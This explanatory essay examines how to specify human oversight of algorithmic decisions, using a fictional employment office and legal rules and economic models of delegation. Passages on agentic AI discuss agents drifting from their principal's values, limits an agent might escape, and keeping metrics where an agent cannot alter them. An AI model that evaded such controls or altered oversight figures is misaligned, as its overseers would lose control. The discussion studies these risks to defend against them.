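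The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, says in its guidelines that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", such as by having somebody just press a button. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the person must consider all the relevant data. However, the Dutch authority concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

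SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that lenders use in deciding about loans. In Case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though the lender decides on the loan, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. An employment office whose caseworkers nearly always follow the algorithm therefore can't be sure that their signatures take it outside Article 22. The Austrian dispute involved the same worry.

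Baum and Laux point out that lawyers often treat Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act as if both required the same human role. Many read Article 22 as requiring a person without whom no decision takes effect. Article 14 calls for someone who is able and prepared to correct the process. The same caseworker may have to fill both roles, which Baum and Laux regard as a problem for designers to solve. A caseworker is badly placed to notice errors that come partly from their own habits.

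The Dutch guide breaks "meaningful" down into questions that an organisation can answer: on what basis should assessors go against the algorithm, can they correct its data, do they have more information than it does, and do they know what the organisation expects of them? A director's answers would supply a good part of a role specification.

The guide recommends leaving assessors room to add factors they consider relevant, and warns that without it the decision may still count as solely automated. If the director wrote a closed list of reasons for an override, drift would be easier to detect, but the list could undermine the legal status of the caseworker's decision. An open category for unforeseen reasons would reduce that risk. The authority also accepts that discretion has limits, particularly where an assessor would have to collect sensitive personal data.

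The EDPS uses a different test, which it does not present as an interpretation of the law. Under it, oversight is "meaningful" if active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study would fail this test, although they had the authority and extra information that count under the Dutch guide. An organisation that adopted the EDPS definition would have to measure results before calling its oversight meaningful.

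The EDPS also gives examples of human authority that was limited in practice. When the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Durham, police officers had the final say over a tool that predicted reoffending, but they frequently followed its recommendation. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

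The GDPR's wording may change. In the summer of 2026, the law firm DLA Piper reported that a broader EU proposal on data and privacy was still in the legislative process.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Washington State

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. The Act permits such decisions more widely than the EU does, but it requires safeguards such as a right to human intervention and keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. The public-law rules that Sales described also apply to British authorities.

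Green's survey covers the 2021 version of a Canadian directive and a 2020 Washington State law. The directive applies to federal agencies that use high-risk systems. The Washington law covers only facial recognition by state and local agencies, and requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with a high impact. It at least defines that phrase, as review by trained people with the authority to alter the decision.

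| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers with five abilities, and with competence, training, authority and support | When to override, how much time to allow, when oversight is effective |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | More than token human involvement in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | How much influence the person must have |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, or else safeguards for the person affected | What counts as meaningful, though ministers may make regulations about it |
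| Canadian directive | Human intervention during the process, and a final decision by a human | What the human should check, and when to disagree |
| Washington law | Review by trained people who can alter the decision | What reviewers should look for, and how sure they must be |

An office could comply with any of these rules and still leave its caseworkers guessing what the director wants. The rules mostly require that somebody be able to overrule the system. Lawmakers can hardly specify much more in a text that covers hospitals, banks and police forces, so the organisation has to say what would be a reason to overrule it.

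### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include proposed and enacted laws, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about risk assessments in criminal justice and a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Twenty of them, all enacted or proposed laws, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Others emphasize the human's discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents by searching rather than sampling, so the proportions are weak evidence about oversight policies in general.

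He starts from the finding that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. If that is so, he argues, requiring oversight does harm as well as failing to help. When critics worry that an algorithm is biased or too rigid, the government answers that a human will make the final decision. This weakens their objection, and the agency adopts a system that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the system harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the front-line worker who approved the result.

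The evidence for the first step is much stronger than for the rest. Showing that oversight rules legitimise bad systems would require knowing which systems governments would have dropped without those rules, and Green's survey can't establish that. The Austrian case provides some support, since the advisers' untested power to override helped the AMS win in court, but the data protection authority had banned the system despite that power.

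Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, not removing the humans or banning the algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human overseer. The agency would then publish the justification, and could adopt the system only after public review and approval.

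In the first stage, the fictional office would run a trial. The director could compare decisions by caseworkers alone, by the algorithm alone, and by caseworkers who see its recommendations. If caseworkers who saw the recommendations did no better than caseworkers alone, Green's standard would rule the system out. If they did worse than the algorithm alone, the director would have to publicly defend some other reason for allowing overrides, such as individual justice.

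### Can oversight be made effective?

Crootof and colleagues accept much of Green's evidence but think lawmakers have rarely tried to do oversight properly. They point to US rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, which draw on research into how people and machines work together. They concede that these fields are heavily regulated and that failures in them can kill people, so such costly regulation may not suit less dangerous fields. An employment office, for example, is unlikely to have as much money for training and screen design as a nuclear plant.

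Their list of purposes also limits what Green's evidence can prove, because studies that find no gain in accuracy don't show that a human fails to slow a system down or to treat people with respect. But this argument is open only to those who openly rely on such purposes. A government that promises its reviewers will catch errors can't defend one who misses them by saying that the reviewer treated people with respect.

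The EDPS shares Green's distrust of easy assumptions about human operators, but it proposes structuring their work more carefully rather than ceasing to rely on them. Baum and Laux hold that oversight in the legal sense requires preparedness and the capacity to intervene, so merely occupying the right position isn't enough. This standard is useful for designers but weaker as a reply to Green, because if every failed arrangement counts as not really oversight, no failure can be evidence against oversight.

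The few judges in the mid-Atlantic city who improved on the algorithm are a stronger reply, because they show that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. But they were so hard to identify in advance that a rule requiring human review can't require reviewers like them. Their example supports Green's demand for evidence about a particular arrangement more than it supports general confidence in human review.

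His objection to overseers also applies to his second stage. A public hearing can reassure people without improving anything, especially if few of them attend and the agency wrote all the documents. Whether it does more depends on the evidence from the first stage and on whether anyone at the hearing has the power to refuse.

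## Fixing how far the overseer's authority reaches

The first thing to settle about an overseer's authority is what happens when the overseer does nothing. Suppose one of the twenty caseworkers in the fictional office is ill for a month. If caseworkers have an approval role, about 500 job seekers wait for a decision. If caseworkers have an intervention role, the algorithm's recommendations for those people take effect, perhaps without anyone noticing that a person should have looked at them.

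### Approval and intervention

Writers on automation usually call a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux find this spatial picture unhelpful and define the two positions by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the human can step in to prevent, change or override a decision, or to change or stop the process. Baum and Laux compare the first position, which is the approval role, to a gate, and the second, which is the intervention role, to a switch.

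A mandatory signature is a gate under this definition, even if the person signs everything without reading it. Someone who watches a running system and lets a decision pass makes no causal difference to that decision. Baum and Laux still don't consider the watching idle, because this person would have stopped a defective decision. But the office will struggle to tell a caseworker who checked 500 cases and let them all through from one who never opened the queue.

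Engineers often rank systems by how much they leave to the machine. On a well-known scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while a level 6 computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of causal role the human has, although the scale presents it as one step among several. A director who makes this change to shorten the queue is also deciding that a caseworker who doesn't respond in time, whether ill, busy or careless, will count as agreeing with the algorithm.

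Interventions can come at three points:

- **Synchronous:** the overseer can act before the decision takes effect.
- **Asynchronous:** the overseer reviews past decisions and changes how the system handles later ones.
- **Anticipatory:** the overseer sets limits before the system runs, and revises them in the light of what it does.

Review is synchronous if decisions wait for it, however long the wait. If the office holds its letters until a manager has reviewed the week's recommendations on Friday, the review is synchronous. It is asynchronous if the letters go out every day and the manager reads the log on Friday, because job seekers refused earlier that week already have their letters. An office could describe either arrangement as "weekly review" in its policy.

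The same person can also have different kinds of authority over different decisions. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, but picks its own route unless the driver overrules it. In an emergency it brakes too quickly for anyone to intervene, so the driver can only adjust the braking system's sensitivity beforehand. A role specification should therefore state the kind of authority for each decision on the office's list.

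### The powers an office can grant

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to each action, so a person may be allowed to propose or stop something but not to approve it. The director can choose among at least seven powers for the caseworkers and combine several of them.

| Power | If the overseer does nothing | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
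| Approve | No decision takes effect | A person has to act on every case | Cases queue up, and approval can become a habit |
| Veto | The recommendation takes effect after a set time | Overseers can concentrate on doubtful cases | Unread cases go through |
| Override with reasons | The recommendation stands | The office learns why people depart from it | Agreeing is less work than disagreeing |
| Override with a second signature | The recommendation stands | A colleague can catch a bad override | The colleague can also block a good one |
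| Override in one direction only | The recommendation stands | It guards against the more harmful mistake | Mistakes of the other kind remain |
| Override only within a score band | The recommendation stands | Overseers spend their time where they can help most | People outside the band can't get an exception |
| Stop the system | The system carries on | It deals with faults that affect many people | Correct recommendations stop too |

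A veto is narrower than an override, because it stops a recommendation without replacing it. If a caseworker vetoes a recommendation to refuse a job seeker a course, the job seeker still hasn't been given the course. The office therefore also has to settle who decides after a veto, and by when.

Having to give reasons can discourage an overseer from rejecting a recommendation if accepting it requires none. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends the next step in immigration cases. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain themselves if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also objects more generally to unclear guidance and to "design nudges" towards acceptance. The ICO, the UK's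 data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. Both accounts can be true, since one choice can be harder than the other even without targets.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models how extra work affects such a choice. A person can accept the algorithm's answer or work out the case alone. Suppose the algorithm is right 70% of the time and an official working alone would be right 75% of the time. If the official values a right decision at 1, working alone gains 0.05 on average. An official who would give up 0.1 to avoid that work, including the written explanation, will accept the recommendation despite being the better judge. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. Because the bonus would reward working a case out rather than being right, too large a bonus could also lead to bad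 overrides. The office could instead require a short reason for a random sample of acceptances. But a duty to give reasons can be too light to matter, as in Kentucky, where a few words on the phone were enough.

Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides blocks some correct ones along with wrong ones. Suppose caseworkers propose 150 overrides in a month, and 100 of them are correct. A supervisor who approves 80% of the correct overrides and 30% of the wrong ones lets through 80 correct and 15 wrong. The net number of mistakes corrected rises from 50 to 65, but 20 people are left with a wrong recommendation that a caseworker had spotted. This assumes that the supervisor reads the cases. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, note that intervention becomes harder when several superiors have to agree on it. Here, that would leave the algorithm with more influence.

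Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk to women who have reported violence by a partner or former partner, and police protection depends on the result. Officers can raise the automatic score but not lower it. There is a good argument for this rule, because underestimating the risk can lead to a death, while overestimating it wastes police time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System* (2024) reports that officers keep the score in 95% of cases, and concludes that the system is in effect making the decision. But the 95% figure comes from a 2014 source, so it may not describe current practice. It is also a poor measure of agreement, because it can include cases where an officer thought the score was too high but could not lower it.

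Child protection in Allegheny County uses a form of score band. According to Xu, reports with a risk score above certain thresholds go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest after seeing the score and other information. Knowing where a band should begin and end is difficult.

### When the overseer should have the last word

In Xu's model, the director sees the algorithm's score and either acts on it or leaves the decision to a caseworker, who also has private information, such as an impression from an interview. If the director's cut-off for the chance of benefiting is 0.4 and the caseworker's is 0.6, they disagree about anyone whose chance, given everything the caseworker knows, lies between the two.

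Under Xu's condition, delegation helps the director when a bad signal lowers the estimate below both of these cut-offs and a good signal raises it above both.

Let p be the score, and suppose the interview is right 70% of the time, both for people who would benefit and for people who would not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the estimate after a good interview is

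0.7p / (0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)),

and after a bad one it is

0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)).

As before, the director assigns a loss of 1.5 to wrongly withholding a course and a loss of 1 to giving a needless one. All three scores below are above her cut-off, so without the caseworker she would give everyone a course.

| Score | Estimate after a good interview | Estimate after a bad interview | Expected loss if everyone gets a course | Expected loss if the caseworker decides |
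|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of 100 people with a score of 0.5, 50 would benefit from a course, but the caseworker wrongly refuses 15 of them because they have a bad interview, for a loss of 22.5. Of the 50 who would not benefit, 15 have a good interview and get a needless course, for a loss of 15. The total loss is 37.5, compared with 50 if everybody had got a course.

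At a score of 0.7, a bad interview lowers the estimate only to 0.5. The director would still give the course, but the caseworker refuses it. Of the 70 people who would benefit, 21 are refused a course, which adds 31.5 to the loss, and nine others get a course they don't need, which adds 9. The total loss of 40.5 is worse than the 30 from following the score. At 0.9, even a bad interview leaves the estimate above both cut-offs, so the caseworker gives everyone a course whatever the interview shows.

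Xu also derives a quick test for ruling out delegation. Delegation can't help unless the gap between the two possible estimates is wider than the gap between the two cut-offs. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that delegation helps. At a score of 0.7, the estimates are 0.34 apart and the cut-offs only 0.2 apart, but delegation still does harm because one of the estimates falls between the cut-offs.

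### Where to draw the band

With these numbers, the caseworker's judgment reduces the director's loss at scores between about 0.39 and 0.61, increases it between about 0.61 and 0.78, and doesn't affect it at other scores. The director could therefore give caseworkers the final decision in the first range and make recommendations binding in the second. At other scores, she can choose between these rules on other grounds, such as the job seeker's claim to individual justice.

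A badly placed band can cancel out the benefit. The office has 1,200 job seekers a month with scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Leaving them to caseworkers avoids the equivalent of 0.125 needless courses per person on average, or 150 in total. If another 1,500 people had scores spread evenly between 0.61 and 0.78, leaving them to caseworkers as well would add the equivalent of about 0.097 needless courses per person, or 146 in total, and cancel nearly all of that benefit. A rule that sent every score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a person because those cases are uncertain would include some of the scores at which caseworkers do harm.

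The band also depends on how good the interview is. If caseworkers were right 80% of the time, their judgment would help at scores from about 0.27 to 0.73, and the expected loss at a score of 0.7 would fall to 0.27. An office that improves its interviews can therefore give its caseworkers authority over a wider band.

The example also shows when a one-way override is safe. This caseworker is stricter than the director, so the director would agree with every course the caseworker awards, and only the refusals can go against the director's aims. An override that only let caseworkers award courses would be harmless but almost useless, because nearly all the savings at scores between 0.4 and 0.6 come from refusing people whom the algorithm wanted to train. The director would do better to let caseworkers award courses at any score but refuse courses only at scores up to 0.61.

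Some useful information would still go unused. At a score of 0.3, a good interview raises the estimate to 0.5, which meets the director's cut-off but not the caseworker's. If the caseworker reported the interview and the decision followed the director's cut-off, the expected loss would fall from 0.45 to 0.345. But a caseworker who knows that a good report leads to a course they consider wasteful may write a less favourable one. Aghion and Tirole find that people may pass on less information when their superior has the final say and sufficiently different aims.

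Xu proves that delegation is worse for the principal at some scores, unless the two cut-offs are the same or the private signal can be conclusive. Xu reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring the principal always to delegate, and therefore counts it among the rules that can make decisions worse. This is a strong reading of a rule that requires effective oversight. A score band also has a legal problem, because a decision at 0.7 that nobody may change looks solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The office could send those cases to a reviewer whose cut-off is closer to the director's.

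### What the calculation assumes

Xu assumes that the caseworker's cut-off and the accuracy of the interview are known, and leaves how a director could estimate them to future work. A wrong guess can have large consequences. A caseworker who is more generous than the director, with a cut-off of 0.2, would improve decisions only at scores between about 0.22 and 0.37. If twenty caseworkers with different cut-offs share one band, it will be wrong for some of them.

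The director could start with a narrow band and widen it as she learns. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly proposes that an organisation adjust the algorithm's share of authority continuously as evidence comes in. For caseworkers, the evidence would come slowly, because the office can only estimate how the people it refused a course would have done on one. If the band changes every week, caseworkers may no longer know what they are allowed to decide.

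The model also allows only two actions. If the office offered both a short course and a long one, an interview might move someone from one to the other, and a single pair of cut-offs could not describe that disagreement.

Finally, the interview has to add information to the score. Baum and Laux distinguish cases where a human and a system reach separate judgments from cases where the human thinks through the system. In the first kind, the human could in principle have formed the same judgment without the system, as when a radiologist considers a patient's history alongside the software's marks on the image. An example of the second kind is a doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that they have adopted its way of assessing risk, even when they override it. A caseworker who reads a low score before the interview and then hears every answer as a sign of low motivation is partly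 counting the score twice. The 70% accuracy then overstates what the interview adds, so the caseworker's band should be narrower than the calculation suggests.

### Who decides in practice

An overseer with a clear right to override may still control very little. Aghion and Tirole explain why with a model in which a subordinate proposes projects to a superior, who can always reverse a proposal. If the superior knows little about the alternatives and the two don't want very different things, the superior does best to accept, because overriding risks choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps all the formal authority.

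Here the caseworker is the superior and the algorithm makes the proposals. Suppose a caseworker works 150 hours a month and needs an hour to learn enough about a person to form an independent view. With 500 cases, the caseworker can do this for at most 30% of them. For the rest, it is usually sensible to accept the algorithm's proposal, so the algorithm has real authority over those cases even if the caseworker is conscientious. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and an employment office may well have both.

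Control over the options is another source of real authority. Suppose the office offers 40 courses and the software shows the caseworker its top three for each job seeker. The caseworker chooses freely among the three, but whoever designed the ranking has ruled out the other 37. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. When the system comes from a vendor, Park calls the result "stacked delegation". The organisation leaves judgment to the system, and the vendor has already limited what the system will recommend.

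Park tested this on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in 20 business scenarios with two options each. One test compared versions of the same model before and after alignment, the training that steers a model towards values its developer has chosen, such as safety and honesty. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it legitimate reasons to. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so, though Park couldn't compare them with their versions from before alignment. The scenarios were artificial, and an employment office's scoring formula works quite differently from a language model. But an office that bought such a model as an adviser might find that rewriting the model's instructions doesn't change its recommendations.

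The remedy is to give overseers rights over the earlier steps as well as the final one. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. The caseworkers, for example, could have a button that shows all forty courses and the right to postpone a decision while someone checks a doubtful record.

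### Authority as a reason to make an effort

Giving people the last word can also be worthwhile because of what they do once they have it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a human and an algorithm. Each may discover which option is best. Whichever has the last word uses its own discovery if it made one, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. The human has to put in more effort to have a better chance of discovery.

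If the algorithm has the last word, the human's effort is wasted whenever the algorithm finds an answer, so the human has less reason to try. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". In a numerical example, the director's favourite option is worth 1 to her and the caseworker's favourite is worth 0.8. The caseworker values the director's favourite half as much as their own. The burden of effort rises with the square of the caseworker's chance of success.

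| Algorithm's success rate | Who has the last word | Caseworker's success rate | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Caseworker | 80% | 0.72 |
| 40% | Algorithm | 60% | 0.69 |
| 80% | Caseworker | 60% | 0.80 |
| 80% | Algorithm | 20% | 0.83 |

With the weaker algorithm, the director does better if the caseworker has the last word, even though the caseworker doesn't always choose what she would. With the stronger one, the caseworker's extra effort no longer makes up for that. (The working paper also has a shortcut formula for this kind of cost, but it turns a ratio upside down and would always favour the algorithm. The figures in the table come from the paper's payoff equations.)

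A better algorithm makes caseworkers try less under either arrangement. In this example, the director would get 0.80 without an algorithm, so buying the weaker one makes the office worse off. That result depends on caseworkers always finding the best option when they work alone, which real ones don't. But it illustrates the risk of judging an algorithm without considering how the people around it will respond.

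Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may prefer a deliberately worse algorithm. One type they list, the "antagonistic" algorithm, proposes options the human dislikes so that the human works harder to avoid them. Xu similarly finds that a principal who expects to leave the decision to a biased agent may gain from an algorithm that is as informative as possible in one direction and less so in the other. Both designs would manipulate the overseer, and a job seeker whose caseworker didn't check would get the bad recommendation. Xu also suspects that users might notice and stop trusting the system. A public office could more easily defend giving caseworkers real authority over a limited set of cases, and the time to use it.

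### Authority exercised in advance

So far the algorithm has made one recommendation per person, and somebody could review it before it took effect. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through many steps, such as sending messages or changing bookings, without asking each time. Suppose the office uses one to arrange interviews and collect documents, and it takes 60,000 small actions a month, or 3,000 for each caseworker. At two minutes per approval, each caseworker would spend 100 hours a month approving actions, which is two thirds of their working time.

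Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that neither of the usual kinds of review works well for AI agents. Approving every step removes the reason for having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns later is too coarse and may come after the harm. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them, although the leader regards supervising students as one of her main duties. The pattern resembles value drift, but a series of reasonable steps can produce it even without an overseer whose values differ.

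Baum and colleagues therefore want the human to exercise authority mainly before the agent acts. They call the result a "normative agenda", a written and revisable statement with four kinds of content. For the office's agent it could include:

- **Purposes:** get every job seeker to an interview, and don't trade this off against a shorter queue.
- **Boundaries:** the agent may send reminders and move appointments, but may not cancel a place on a course.
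- **Considerations:** silence usually means that someone isn't interested, but not if they have been ill or have no reliable internet access.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand the case to a caseworker after two unanswered messages, and pause if one group's missed interviews reach twice the office average.

The third entry can't be a complete list. Baum and colleagues expect further facts to overturn any general rule in some cases, so they ask only for what the principal can state now, in a form she can revise. After the agent has run for a while, she inspects what it did, looks for considerations she missed, and changes the agenda for the next round. Baum and Laux make the possibility of revision part of their definition, so setting a limit that nobody can revisit while the system is in use counts as design rather than human intervention.

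This changes who has authority as well as when they use it. The person who writes the agenda settles in advance thousands of small questions that caseworkers would otherwise have answered. In the office, that person should be the director or someone she has assigned, since many of the entries are choices about values. Caseworkers still handle the cases that the agent hands over, so their authority depends on what triggers a handover. If the agent hands a case over after five unanswered messages instead of two, caseworkers lose influence over everyone whose case would have reached them earlier.

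The proposal is a philosophical argument and offers no evidence from an agent in use. It also depends on the agent keeping to the agenda. Baum and colleagues list three ways to achieve this: training the agent to respond to the agenda, building restrictions into it, and placing restrictions around it, such as limits on which systems it can reach. If none of these works, the agenda doesn't constrain the agent. Escalation has the same weakness if the agent has to notice that a trigger applies. The office should therefore count missed interviews in its booking system, where the agent can't change the figures, and have that system pause the agent.

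## Writing down when to depart from a recommendation

A caseworker can have the power and time to change a recommendation without knowing which disagreements justify a change. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for recruitment systems built on language models, turns the EU's oversight duty into questions, including when it would be appropriate to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes role clarity as the overseer knowing that they may override. Kentucky's judges knew they could override recommendations, but they had to work out for themselves what counted as a good reason.

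### Missing facts, errors and disagreements

The clearest reason for an override is a relevant fact about the applicant that the algorithm lacks. Suppose an applicant scores 0.33, below the director's cut-off of 0.4, but shows the caseworker a letter from a warehouse that will hire her as soon as she has a forklift licence. If the director had read the letter, she would have given the applicant the course under the same policy, so a caseworker who gives it is applying that policy with better information.

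Good overseers may well work like this. *Man and machine* (2026), which covers research on AI in the courts, describes a further test from the mid-Atlantic bail study. The researchers added facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, to a statistical model of the judges' decisions. This improved its predictions for the judges who outperformed the algorithm and worsened them for the others. The result suggests that the better judges picked out the relevant facts more systematically, though the study covered only 62 judges.

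Some facts should not count as reasons to depart from a recommendation, even though the caseworker knows them. The office may have deliberately left a fact out of the score, as it might with citizenship. Other facts are already in the score, so a caseworker who marks an applicant down for being 58 counts age twice. *Man and machine* reports that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges in Virginia departed from recommendations, but an employment office could hardly accept marital status or race as grounds for doing so.

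The further a score is from the cut-off, the stronger the new fact has to be. Suppose a fact is L times as common among people who would benefit from a course as among people who would not. By Bayes' rule, it lifts an applicant with score p to the cut-off c only if L is at least

[c / (1 − c)] / [p / (1 − p)].

To raise a score to the cut-off of 0.4, L must be about 1.4 for a score of 0.33, 2.7 for a score of 0.2, and 6 for a score of 0.1. An interview that is right 70% of the time has an L of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Such an interview is therefore enough at 0.33 but not at 0.2, while a firm job offer might be enough even at 0.1. Caseworkers needn't calculate this, but the office can give them examples of weak and strong facts.

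A caseworker who overrides a recommendation because of a suspected error should usually report the error too. If the record has the wrong year of birth, the caseworker can correct it and run the score again. But suppose the intake form has no entry for foreign diplomas, so the algorithm treats 80 people a month as unqualified, and each of the twenty caseworkers sees about four of them. A caseworker who notices the problem should override the recommendation for those four so they don't have to wait for a repair, and report the problem so the other 76 aren't left with the wrong score.

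Front-line staff can sometimes notice such faults. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that call workers at a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk. Finding the cause takes other skills. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Caseworkers are domain experts, so their reports need to reach someone who understands the model.

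A caseworker who disagrees with the policy should object to it and follow the recommendation in the meantime. Someone who thinks a needless course is worse than a missed one has no new fact and has found no error. If such disagreement were a ground for override, an applicant's chance of a course would depend on which of twenty people got the file.

Such overrides can also affect other caseworkers' applicants if the office uses them to retrain its algorithm. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. It argues that algorithms should learn from overrides because each one records which action an expert preferred for a particular patient. That makes sense where the expert and the hospital want the same thing. In the fictional office, refusals by a caseworker with a private cut-off of 0.6 would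 train the algorithm towards that cut-off, and applicants whose own caseworkers agree with the director would lose courses too.

Caseworkers are often the first to see that a policy is doing harm, so the office should answer their objections by a fixed date. They may also be tempted to present an objection to the policy as a fact about the applicant, for instance by writing "lacks motivation". The office can ask them to record something a colleague could check, such as a missed appointment or what the applicant said. The drawback is that some accurate impressions are hard to put into words.

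### Unlawful and cruel policies

Caseworkers may refuse to issue an unlawful decision, but they can be wrong about the law. German civil service law has a procedure for officials who doubt that an order is lawful. They must tell their superior, and then the next superior if the order stands. If the second superior confirms the order, they must carry it out, unless doing so would violate human dignity or they can recognise that it is an offence.

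This procedure may not protect a job seeker well, because the superiors may have written the policy themselves. The fictional office could instead send the question to a legal officer who doesn't report to the director, and hold back any refusal until the officer answers. An unnecessary delay of two days usually does less harm than an unlawful refusal.

A lawful policy can still be cruel in a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose applicants who miss two interviews go to the back of the queue, and a father missed both because his child was dying in hospital. The director almost certainly didn't mean the rule to apply to him, so the caseworker should hold the decision and ask for an exception.

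But if the director has heard the objections to a harsh rule and kept it, the caseworker can protest again or ask for other work, but has no authority to override it. A role specification can settle only what the office authorises, not whether the caseworker ought to obey, and some people in that position may be right to refuse and take the consequences.

### A vague instruction and a usable one

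Many organisations would write something like this: "The caseworker makes the final decision and should use professional judgment where a recommendation does not seem appropriate." The fictional office could write this instead:

*Follow the recommendation unless one of these points applies.*

1. *You know a fact about the applicant that the score leaves out and that makes a lasting job after the course clearly more or less likely. Override, and write down what you saw or heard. Never use citizenship, race or marital status.*
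2. *The record contains a mistake. Correct it and run the score again. If the system won't accept the correction, or you think the score is wrong for a whole type of applicant, tell the designers the same day and decide your own case on the facts you can confirm.*
3. *You disagree with the cut-off, the aims or the balance between groups. Follow the recommendation and send your objection to the director, who answers within two weeks.*
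4. *The decision looks unlawful, or would do serious harm that the policy doesn't seem to foresee. Don't issue it. Ask the legal officer, who answers within two working days and can grant urgent exceptions.*
5. *Nothing above fits, but the result looks plainly wrong for this person. Ask a second caseworker. If you both think so, override and describe the case.*

Three applicants show the difference.

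| Applicant | Vague instruction | Usable instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job offer that depends on a forklift licence; score 0.33, no course recommended | One caseworker gives the course; another assumes that the score allows for such things | Course, under point 1 |
| Trained abroad as a nurse, but the record lists her as unqualified; score 0.31, no course recommended | A careful caseworker gives her the course, and the form stays as it is | Course, under point 2, and the designers look for others with the same problem |
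| Aged 58; score 0.45, course recommended, but the caseworker would rather spend the money on younger people | This caseworker refuses, while a colleague would have agreed | Course, under point 3, and an objection goes to the director |

The vague instruction can lead to a good decision for the first two applicants if they meet the right caseworker. For the third, it allows two opposite decisions, and the director couldn't fault either. The longer instruction still requires judgment, since somebody has to decide whether the warehouse's letter is genuine and what "clearly" means.

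### What to tell the overseers

Caseworkers can't follow even the longer instruction if they don't know which facts went into the score or why the cut-off is where it is. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish four things that somebody may have to explain: the prediction, the recommendation, the applied decision and the resulting change in society. The director and the caseworkers need different information about them, which in the fictional office could look like this:

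| To be explained | For the caseworkers | For the director |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Which facts the score uses, and where it is unreliable | How accurate the scores are for each group |
| Recommendation | The cut-off and the reason for it | How many people in each group would get a course |
| Applied decision | The director's aims, and the office's results so far | How caseworkers decide, and why they depart from recommendations |
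| Change in society | What the courses should change over several years | Forecasts for different ways in which caseworkers might behave |

Most explanation methods explain only predictions and recommendations. These explanations help a caseworker find a missing fact or a data error, but they can also make people too trusting. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an algorithm's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

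Explaining the change in society matters because a decision that looks sensible this month can defeat the office's aims over several years. Suppose caseworkers give fewer courses to people over 55 because few of them find work. Older job seekers then fall further behind in qualifications, even fewer find work, and the caseworkers' judgment appears correct in the next year's figures. The office could show forecasts of employment by age group for different patterns of overrides. Such forecasts are uncertain, and the Vienna group did not test whether they would change what real overseers do.

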